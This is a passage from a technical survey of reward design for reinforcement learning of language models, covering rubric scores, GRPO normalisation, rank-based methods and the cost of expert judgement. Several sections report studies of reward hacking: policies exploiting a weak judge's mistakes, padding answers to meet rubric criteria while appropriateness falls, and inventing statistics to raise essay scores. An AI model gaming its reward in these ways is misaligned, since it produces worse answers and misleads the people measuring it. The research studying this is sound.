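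A common unit is harder to achieve. Gunjal and colleagues divide each score by the rubric's total weight to make rewards comparable across prompts with different rubrics, but this only puts the rewards on the same range, from 0 to 1. Two rubrics from their appendix illustrate the problem. One is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The other is for a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. Each rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3.

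Suppose an answer to the medical question gives the wrong dose but meets every other criterion. It loses 1.0 and scores 0.81. An answer to the chemistry question that names the wrong solvent but meets every other criterion gets the same score. Correcting either error adds 0.19 to the reward, even though correcting the dose might save a life and correcting the solvent might save a student a mark.

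As with scores anchored between a baseline and a reference, someone would have to supply a weight for each prompt, and GRPO would cancel it.

For a given prompt, the weights determine which improvements training favours. A range from 0.3 to 1.0 means that one criterion can count for at most about three times as much as another, whatever is at stake. It is doubtful that a language model assigns these weights well. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The difference may be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to trust the labels.

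Model-written criteria can also contain mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the error. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", with a weight of −1. If training had kept this wording with the positive weight used for pitfalls, it would have rewarded answers that left out the warning.

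### When marks bunch at the top

Even with fixed criteria, a judge model can give scores that are too high to be useful. *CogEvol* (2026), a report by the company CogEvol and Tsinghua University, describes models that turn a teacher's brief into slides or interactive web pages. Part of the reward comes from judge models that rate screenshots from 0 to 5 on qualities such as layout and scientific correctness.

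Under the original instructions, one model's pages averaged 4.88 for scientific correctness, and 91% received full marks. When nearly every page gets the same score, a policy has almost nothing to learn from. The developers rewrote the instructions to describe a page at each score level, and the average fell to 3.54 and the share with full marks to 3%.

*CogEvol* then compared the reward with human ratings of 128 pages. With both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. The paper attributes this gap, which looks like severe inflation, to the human rater's greater use of low scores. Whatever its cause, a constant gap would do no harm in GRPO.

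It matters more whether the reward ranks pages in the same order as a person does. With the new instructions, the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings rose from 0.67 to 0.74, where 1 means the same order. The full reward, which includes automatic tests of the page, reached 0.75. But the sample mixed pages from a weak model and a strong one, and covered only eight prompts. Some of the correlation could come from telling the two models apart, which is easier than ranking one model's attempts at the same prompt.

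The developers wanted the reward to differ from the human rating on some pages. An automatic test had marked 18 pages as broken, and the rater gave 13 of them a little credit because they looked complete, even though their controls did nothing. The reward was zero for all 18, because a policy that earns partial credit for broken pages will learn to make more of them.

An earlier version of the reward judged only how pages looked, so it didn't measure whether an educational game could be played. When games made up a third of the training prompts, game scores fell by 12 points. The developers added a program that operates the controls, then retrained from the same starting point on the same data, and game scores rose by about 6 points instead. A larger model trained on the old reward scored 18.8 out of 100 on games under the new reward, while the version retrained on the new reward scored 57.6.

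### Satisfying the rubric with a worse answer

No program can test a medical answer the way *CogEvol* tests a game. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training relies on a judge model alone. The team, which includes Gunjal, also works at Scale AI. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific prompts with automatically generated rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel.

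At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the policy's new reward came from the judge's mistakes. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

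The most common mistake was to give full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. If a rubric required an answer to name a drug *and* explain its risks, the judge might give full credit for the name alone. Other mistakes were to credit a claim that the answer only implied, or to accept an answer that covered the right topic but didn't make the required statement. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, and each type made up nearly the same share of the total.

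These findings bear on *Rubrics as Rewards*, which also used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, but they don't invalidate its gains. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with this judge, the HealthBench score first improved, then lost a quarter of the improvement as training continued. With the stronger judge, the score kept rising until the end of training. A weak judge can therefore produce real gains for a while, but the developer has to work out when to stop training.

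Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure the probability the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. If the policy has learned to meet the rubric's requirements by default, this probability is close to the one it assigns with the rubric. In every run, the measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

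A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel of three judges compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

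The weighting of the rubrics may explain why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or unwanted material is absent carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others it met fell slightly. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but impossible to list every way an answer might mislead.

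One weakness of this evidence is that language models without a rubric may also misjudge long medical answers. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

### Buying back a serious mistake

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies a stricter test, measuring medical answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that the policy never trained on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A strong judge model marks both.

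Training a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of criteria raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion. A policy can miss the decision that matters and recover the points by meeting easier criteria, as answer B does in the example. To test this before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

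Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. In the example, the criteria about the doctor and aspirin could form one group, with a weight of 1.9, and the three about home care could form another, with a weight of 1.3. Answer A still scores 0.59, but B gets credit for only the second group and drops from 0.69 to 0.41.

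Grouping also changes what the policy gains from improving on one criterion. Suppose the policy meets each criterion independently, with probability $p_j$ for criterion $j$. The average reward then rises with $p_i$ at a rate of

$$\frac{W_g}{W}\times\prod_{j\in g,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

where $g$ is the group that contains criterion $i$, $W_g$ is that group's weight and $W$ is the weight of all the groups together. If the policy almost never recommends the doctor, avoiding aspirin earns it almost nothing. ProRubric also adds a sentence to each group that describes when the answer fails regardless of what else it contains, for instance if it delays urgent care.

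| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The comparison is persuasive because the weighted sum, the grouped version and the overall score all use the same wording for the criteria. Changing the weights made no difference, and neither did making the answers 42% shorter. The length result matters because some evaluations, including OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, now penalise longer answers on HealthBench, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. This penalty makes the benchmark fairer but may not fix the cause of the problem.

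In medicine, the single overall score did as well as ProRubric, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that implicit aggregation works best. In science, the score recovered little of the loss, and ProRubric's rewritten groups did better.

ProRubric recovered only a little over a third of the loss in appropriateness. Credit still adds up across groups, so extra material still raises the total, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Training the same model to imitate a published set of medical answers did better, reaching 66.3 for appropriateness with about the same coverage, although it lowered the score on a medical exam by almost 6 points. A developer with good example answers may not need reinforcement learning on rubrics for this task.

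The damage also varies by subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a rubric also almost always preferred the trained writing model to the untrained one. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that a model may work extra material into a piece of writing instead of adding it at the end. Rubric rewards therefore seem safer for writing than for advice where one decision matters more than everything else.

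### Rubrics that change during training

Several other remedies alter the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewords and reweights the criteria in response to the policy's errors during training, but keeps the original rubric's requirements.

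*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and revises the whole reward. Every five training steps, an automated designer examines recent answers and their scores, looks for a weakness, and proposes several changes, such as rewording a criterion, replacing a graded score with a penalty for a specific flaw, or combining the scores differently. The system scores the same recent answers with the old and new versions and adopts a change only if it corrects the weakness without spoiling scores that were already sound.

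If a policy starts inventing statistics to make its essays more convincing, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower the score of an essay that does well on the other criteria. A penalty can target the invented statistics directly.

Li and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on writing and role-play, and averaged the marks of three judge models. They also counted how often answers showed signs of exploiting the reward, using categories that the designer never saw.

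| Reward | Writing score | Role-play score | Exploitation in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |
| EvoRS, revising only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 | – |
| Final EvoRS reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | – |

The gain over fixed rubrics is large in role-play but only half a point in writing. The last row shows that training with EvoRS's final reward from the beginning did little better than training with a fixed rubric. This suggests that no single rubric would have been good enough, however carefully written, because different weaknesses appear as the policy changes.

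After the reward is revised, a score of 0.7 may not represent the same quality as it did at the start of training. GRPO can tolerate this because it compares only answers scored by the same version of the reward. To track progress, a developer has to rescore old answers, as CogEvol's developers do for their baselines whenever their reward changes. The revisions also reduce the role of human judgement. In EvoRS, the automated designer decides what counts as a weakness, so a flaw it can't recognise will stay in the reward however often it revises the rubric.

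## Training by rank and by comparison with reference answers

Ratings, prices and rubric scores are all meant to measure how good an answer is. Some researchers argue that training should use only the order of such scores, not their size, because reward models and judge models may be better at ordering answers than at measuring how far apart they are. This is the opposite of relying on grounded scores, although GRPO already discards much of the information a grounded score would add.

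### What GRPO does to a score

Suppose GRPO draws two answers to each prompt. The answers score 0 and 100 on a prompt about a medicine, and 0 and 1 on a prompt about a birthday invitation. Subtracting each prompt's average gives −50 and +50 on the first prompt and −0.5 and +0.5 on the second. This step is harmless because it removes only the zero point. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is 50 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, so the advantages are −1 and +1 on both. With more than two answers, the division preserves their relative spacing on a prompt but still removes the size of the overall gap.

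A developer who pays for grounded scores therefore has to drop the division. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant from 2025, does this:

$$A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this is the same, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the average reward of the *other* answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted that average when they trained a Llama model with REINFORCE. The medical answers now have a hundred times as much influence on training as the invitations. But one mistaken score of 100 can outweigh many correct small ones. A developer could cap extreme scores, but then the most serious errors would all count the same.

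Most research on this division concerns verifiable rewards, where the spread depends on how often the policy succeeds. If it solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives what each method maximises when groups are large. Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$, while GRPO maximises the average of

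$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}, \qquad\text{whose slope is}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

A one-percentage-point gain in success rate therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt the policy solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

Under GRPO, a prompt's total influence is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p is the share of its answers that are right, so evenly split prompts have the most influence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it describes GRPO as nearly ignoring these prompts. A lone right answer among eight does get a larger advantage, 2.65, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right.

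*DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO also favours some prompts, because a prompt's influence is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on it, so very hard prompts contribute little. But this weighting follows from maximising average success, since a small change to the model barely moves a success rate close to 0 or 1. It may slow learning on hard prompts, but it doesn't change the unit of reward.

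Dividing by the spread can even distort training on a single prompt if the same answer can score differently from one occasion to the next. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that the division makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain outcomes. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, the policy predicts 70% or 90%, and the reward is minus the squared error. The 90% prediction scores 0.08 higher if the event happens and 0.32 lower if it doesn't, so the two predictions are equally good on average (0.8 × 0.08 = 0.2 × 0.32). After the division, the 90% prediction gets +1 four times out of five and −1 the other time, so training favours it.

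Human scores could cause the same problem. If most readers find one answer slightly better than another, a few find it much worse, and a single reader scores each group of answers, GRPO will favour the answer most readers prefer even when the other has the higher average score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* shows that if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, the expected advantage is proportional to the true advantage.

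*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping the division raised a Llama model's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average across tasks. Both experiments show that training works without the division, but neither used human scores, so they don't show how much a common unit helps.

### Group Ordinal Policy Optimization

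Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, go in the other direction. They point out that reward models learn from comparisons, so their most reliable output is which of two answers is better. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) therefore discards the rewards after using them to rank the answers. The best answer gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

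$$A_i = 2-\frac{4\,(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's rank, with 1 for the best. The table shows their example with five answers.

| Reward | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's advantage | −0.92 | −0.33 | −0.26 | −0.20 | 1.71 |
| GOPO's advantage | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the reward of 3.0 is a mistake, GRPO pushes the policy strongly towards that answer and away from the other four. GOPO still favours it, but also favours the second-best answer. If the reward is right, GOPO treats the best answer's lead of 2.9 over the second-best like the second-best's lead of 0.1 over the third.

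Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise texts and to chat, sampling eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared the answers of models trained with GOPO and GRPO for the same number of steps. At the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO model won 54% to 58% of comparisons on summaries and 56% to 59% on chat, depending on how randomly it sampled text. The smaller GOPO models won 49% to 58%. In several runs, GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

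Some of that speed may come from larger advantages rather than from the use of ranks. Choi and colleagues calculate that the average squared advantage is 1 for GRPO and $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$ for GOPO, or 1.71 with eight answers, so GOPO's typical advantage is about 31% larger. Larger advantages also make the penalty for drift relatively weaker, and the GOPO policies did move away from the starting model faster. Comparing GOPO with a version of GRPO whose advantages are multiplied by 1.31 would separate the effect of ranks from the effect of larger advantages.

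The win rate is also ordinal, so it ignores how much better the winning answer is, and it gives every prompt the same weight. A model that improves two invitations and gets one dose wrong would win two comparisons out of three, so the win rate can't detect the failure that Zhao and colleagues predict.

GOPO makes that failure an explicit rule, because its advantages rise in equal steps with rank, as points do in the Borda count. In the example with strategies A, B and C, suppose each group contains one answer from each strategy. Over the three prompts, A gets 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, C gets 0 and B gets −2, whether C is nearly as good as the best strategy or nearly worthless. GRPO would do better here if it were given the true values. When C is the best strategy, its advantages total 1.19 and A's total 0.41. When C is the worst, its total falls to −1.78. GRPO succeeds because it keeps the spacing on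 each prompt and the gap from best to worst is the same on all three. If the gaps differed, as they do between the medicine and the invitation, GRPO could fail as well.

The impossibility result therefore applies fully to GOPO. Ranks can still be the better choice if the spacing between a reward model's scores is mostly noise, because GRPO would preserve that noise. The experiments are consistent with this, but they don't measure how accurate the spacing was.

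*ArenaRL* (2026) gets its ranks from a tournament instead of a reward model. A judge model compares the answers to a prompt, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and the method converts the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0. It then applies GRPO's formula to these rewards, so when there are no ties, its advantages equal GOPO's multiplied by a constant. The tasks include travel planning and long-form web research, where many answers are similarly good and scoring each one separately can hide real differences. A tournament may well produce a more accurate ranking, but it discards the same information about stakes.

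### Several dimensions instead of one score

According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), another weakness of a reward model that returns a single number is that the policy tends to exploit whichever quality affects the number most, such as length, while other qualities get worse. The paper's method, GPRL, replaces this reward model with the General Preference Model, an existing model that learns from comparisons and assigns each answer a position in several planes.

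With a single plane, each answer is a point on a circle at an angle $\theta$, and the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is

$$P(y_i\succ y_j\mid x)=\sigma\big(\lambda(x)\,\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big)$$

Three answers at 0°, 120° and 240° form a cycle, which a single reward per answer can't represent. With $\lambda=1$, the second beats the first 70% of the time, the third beats the second as often, and the first beats the third.

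A training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the preference model places each of them in three planes.
2. In each plane $l$, the algorithm averages an answer's scores against the other seven, which gives $\hat s_l^{(i)}$.
3. It standardises these averages within the plane, as GRPO does with rewards.
4. It adds up the results, weighting each plane by a number $\lambda_l(x)$ that the preference model sets for the prompt:

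$$A_i=\sum_{l}\lambda_l(x)\,\frac{\hat s_l^{(i)}-\mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the mean and standard deviation in plane $l$. Standardising each plane separately prevents a plane from dominating just because its raw differences are large. A monitor also tracks each plane's share of the variation between answers. If one plane's share grows too far beyond its initial level, the algorithm reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the penalty for drift.

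Umer and colleagues compared GPRL with GRPO. For GRPO, they used a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same preference data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method for three passes over the prompts.

| Test | GRPO | GPRL |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.69 | 8.33 |
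| WildBench (out of 100) | 35.4 | 38.0 |

GPRL's answers on AlpacaEval were also about 15% shorter, although the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, tends to favour long ones. The comparison somewhat disadvantages GRPO, whose performance peaked before the third pass and then declined. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the difference is only two or three wins.

The ability to represent cycles probably explains little of the gain. One plane is enough to represent a cycle, but GPRL scored only 44.2% on AlpacaEval with one plane, compared with 56.5% with three. Standardising all the planes together instead of separately lowered the score by about 4 points and made answers longer. Turning off the monitor lowered it by 3.7 points after three passes and 8.7 after five. These results suggest that GPRL helps mainly by keeping training from optimising a single quality at the expense of the rest.

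Standardising each plane discards its unit, just as GRPO discards the unit of the whole reward. If eight answers are almost equally accurate but differ greatly in length, the small differences in accuracy are scaled to the same spread as the large differences in length. The weights $\lambda_l(x)$ can correct this only as far as we can learn from comparisons how much each quality matters.

The weights let some prompts influence training more than others, because GPRL doesn't divide by the spread again after adding up the planes. However, the preference model learns $\lambda_l(x)$ from people's choices, so it is high when they choose decisively, which they may do over a spelling mistake but not over a wrong dose. GPRL learns only from comparisons, so the impossibility result applies to it too, unless noise happens to reveal the values.

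### IRPM, a judge that learns to score from comparisons

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, that comparing every pair of 100 answers takes nearly 5,000 comparisons, while scoring each answer separately takes only 100 scores. A judge that scores answers one at a time usually has to learn from human scores, which cost more to collect than comparisons. *IRPM* trains such a judge from comparisons alone.

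For each pair, the judge assesses the chosen answer several times without seeing the rejected one, writing a short critique and a score each time. It assesses the rejected answer separately in the same way. Sampling makes the scores vary. The reward for score $s_i^c$ of the chosen answer is its average margin over the $G$ scores of the rejected answer, passed through the logistic curve:

$$r_i^c=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma\big(s_i^c-s_j^r\big)$$

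Suppose the chosen answer gets scores of 8, 7 and 6 and the rejected one gets 7, 5 and 4. The rewards for the chosen answer's assessments are 0.89, 0.78 and 0.63. Those for the rejected answer's are 0.50, 0.85 and 0.94, with the lowest score getting the highest reward. GRPO then makes the higher-rewarded assessments of each answer more likely. Over many pairs, the judge learns to write critiques that lead to high scores for answers people chose and low scores for those they rejected.

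Song and colleagues trained the judge on about 21,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3, leaving out pairs where people had only a slight preference. They report that it beat earlier judges of single answers by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks and came close to the best pairwise judges. It also led to better policies than pairwise judges did, using much less computation.

They describe the scores as comparable across candidate sets, meaning that an answer keeps its score when the answers around it change. This is useful, but it doesn't give the scores a common unit across prompts. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so the judge can earn the same reward if it gives 9 to both the right dose and the charming invitation, and 3 to both the wrong dose and the clumsy invitation. Training even encourages this, because the reward keeps rising as the gap widens, regardless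 of the stakes. The judge's scores look cardinal, but it learns them from ordinal data, so the impossibility result still applies. The benchmarks can't reveal the problem because they never compare answers to different prompts.

### Opponents from the group and fixed opponents

An answer's rank depends on which answers it is compared with. GOPO and ArenaRL compare it with other answers that the policy has just written. *Writing-Zero* (2025) also uses the current group, picking one answer at random and comparing the others with it. The answers used for comparison therefore improve along with the policy, and nobody has to write a reference answer.

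One drawback of rank-based rewards is that they can't show progress. If an answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats, the average in every group is one half, however good the policy becomes. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, warns that its reward curve can't show whether training has converged, so it relies on separate tests.

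*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group, GRPO trains each answer to beat the others rather than to raise the group's total reward. With win rates, the total can't rise, because one answer's gain is another's loss. The update still pushes the policy towards answers that beat its current ones, in the same direction as the self-play in Nash learning.

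This becomes a problem if a developer adds a bonus for variety, such as a reward for stories that differ from the others in the group. Variety benefits both answers in a pair equally, so it can't help one beat the other. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO gives such a bonus less than half its intended weight in groups of any size, and none in groups of two. They propose crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group instead.

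*Tournament Style RL*, also presented at ICML in 2026, compares new answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Before training, the researchers collect a small number of references of varying quality and rank them. During training, a judge model compares each new answer with every reference, and the answer's score is the share of comparisons it wins. With five references, an answer that beats three scores 0.6. One wrong judgement changes the score by 0.2, whereas with a single reference it would change the score by 1.

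*Tournament Style RL* reports clearly better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and human judges agreed in blind comparisons. Since the references don't change, a rising score means that the policy is beating more of them, though it could be doing so by exploiting the judge. *Echo-N1* (2025), on training for empathetic conversation, found that a policy began to exploit a reward model after about 3,000 samples when the reward was the model's raw score. Scoring each answer by its chance of beating a fixed reference delayed the problem but didn't eliminate it.

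### Three scoring designs in QUEST

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) had to choose a scoring method for training research agents that search the web and write reports with citations. The agents had up to 35 billion parameters. A language model wrote the tasks and rubrics, so the training involved no human judgements.

In the team's first design, a judge model scored each criterion of a report as 0 (not satisfied), 0.5 (partially satisfied) or 1 (satisfied). About half of the reports scored close to 1, so the scores barely separated good reports from poor ones. The team thought the judge scored reports too high because it had nothing to compare them with.

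They then had a stronger teacher model write a report for each task, and the judge decided whether the agent's report won, tied or lost against it. Early in training the agent lost almost every time, so nearly all rewards were zero and it had almost nothing to learn from.

The third design keeps the reference report but measures how far the agent's report falls short of it. The judge sees both reports at once and scores each of them from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted sum gives each report an overall score $J$ between 0 and 1, and the two scores are combined as

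$$\text{Score}=\frac{J(\text{agent})}{J(\text{agent})+J(\text{reference})}$$

Equal reports give 0.5. The team converts this score into five levels of reward:

| Score | Agent's $J$ as a share of the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | About 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

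If the reference scores 0.80 and the agent's report scores 0.70, the ratio is 0.467 and the reward is 0.5. Under the second design, this report would have lost. The ratio also partly corrects for a judge's tendency to score too high, because doubling both scores doesn't change it.

The levels keep small fluctuations in the judge's scores from affecting training, unless a report is close to a boundary. This is useful because Xie and colleagues use GRPO with the usual division by the spread. But their final reward also depends on $f$, the share of citations that support the claims attached to them:

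$$R=s\,(0.75+0.25f)$$

Here $s$ is the reward from the table. If all the reports in a group reach the same level, their rewards differ only because of citations, and dividing by the spread makes even a small difference in citations count as much as a large one.

Reinforcement learning substantially improved the agent's open-ended reports. The final model scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 47.0 for OpenAI's deep research system and 50.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark somewhat favours this reward, because the team took the reward's four general criteria from it. The team also rejected the first two designs in preliminary experiments, so the results show that the third works, but not how much better it made the final agent than the other two would have.

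*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem of constant losses by changing the opponent. The policy competes against models chosen from a pool by their Elo ratings, so that it gets both wins and losses to learn from. But a 50% win rate then corresponds to a different level of performance each time the opponent changes.

### What reference answers would need for a common unit

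Comparing answers with fixed references can provide more information than ranking the policy's own answers against each other. In the three-prompt example, suppose every prompt has references worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and an answer's score is the fraction of them it beats. If the compromise C is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, it beats all four references on the first two prompts and two on the third, for a total score of 2.5. A totals 2 and B totals 1, so training would correctly choose C. If C is instead worth 0.1 on each prompt, it beats no references and comes last, so training would correctly choose A.

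This works because the references have the same evenly spaced values on every prompt. If the references on the first two prompts were all worth between 0.92 and 0.98, C would beat none of them, its total would fall to 0.5, and A would win even though C is better. A developer can't tell from the judge's comparisons which situation is real. The impossibility result therefore still applies to *Tournament Style RL*, because adding references without known values produces a longer and finer ranking but not a common unit.

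The theorem doesn't formally cover QUEST, because QUEST's judge returns numbers as well as comparisons. But QUEST measures each report's score as a fraction of its reference's score, so a report on medicines at 90% gets the same reward as a travel plan at 90%. The unit therefore changes from prompt to prompt, as it does with scores anchored between a baseline and a reference.

Reference answers could give rewards a common unit if people assigned them dollar values. Before training, an expert might value five reference answers to the medical question at between \$10 and \$1,000, and an editor might value five invitations at between \$0.20 and \$2. Comparing a new answer with a reference then shows whether it is worth more or less than a known amount. If an answer beats the \$500 reference but loses to the \$900 one, the algorithm can use an amount between the two as its reward, provided that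 it doesn't divide by the spread. The judge model would make every comparison during training, and people would value only the references. Once the policy beats the best reference on a prompt, its reward there stops rising until someone adds and values a better one.

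## Whether human judgement can keep pace with training

When a policy beats every reference answer, someone has to judge its new answers. Most other ways of supplying grounded scores also need people to keep judging. Zhao and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of both grounded scores and rankings when they contrast the two.

In practice, a developer has a limited number of scores. For grounded scoring to extend reinforcement learning to judged work, the developer must be able to buy enough scores, and a model must predict the scores of answers that nobody has read. Training must not exploit the mistakes in those predictions, and the people who gave the scores must have been able to recognise good work.

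### The price of expert scores

A hypothetical training run with 128 prompts per step, 8 answers per prompt and 500 steps produces 512,000 answers. If a person needs half an hour to score each one, scoring them all takes 256,000 hours, which is a year's work for 128 people. If people score only 10,000 answers and a model learns to predict the scores of the rest, the human scoring takes 5,000 hours.

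Grading professional work can take much longer than half an hour. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tasks that OpenAI built with professionals from 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's on the same task, without being told which was which. An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which costs \$86 at median wages. The true cost is probably higher, because the experts had much more experience than the typical worker. Doing the tasks took 404 minutes on average, so grading the work took about a quarter as long as producing it.

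| Invented example | Answers | Hours at 30 minutes each | Hours at 109 minutes each | Cost at \$86 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score every answer | 512,000 | 256,000 | 930,000 | \$44 million |
| Score a sample to train a predictor | 10,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 | \$860,000 |

An expert who has already read the task and its files will judge a second answer faster, so the figures in the last two columns may be too high. But those figures include only one judgement per answer, and Patwardhan and colleagues used three graders for each piece of work.

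A large developer could afford either sum, but scoring every answer would also be slow. Each training step produces 1,024 answers. Even with 1,000 experts working at once, a step would take almost two hours and the whole run about 116 eight-hour days. The computers would be idle for most of that time. So the developer would still need a predictor.

Choosing which answers to compare can reduce the number of judgements needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the policy continually as new choices between answers arrive. Their reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, which the algorithm uses to select the most informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm matched ordinary RLHF trained on a fixed set of 200,000. At \$86 per choice, that would save more than \$15 million.

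Asghari and colleagues also expect their method to achieve with a million choices what would otherwise take a billion, but this thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. The method learns from choices, so it needs fewer comparisons but doesn't give them a common unit. A similar algorithm might select which answers to score rather than compare, but the saving could be different.

It is hard to say how many scores would be enough. Wang and colleagues got a large gain on chat prompts with 7,118 filtered pairs, but research reports vary in more ways than chat answers, and the predictor has to cover every subject the policy trains on.

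### How well a model predicts an expert's verdict

Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate their experts. They measured agreement as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-|H-A|\big]$$

where $H$ is an expert's verdict and $A$ the grader's. A verdict is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

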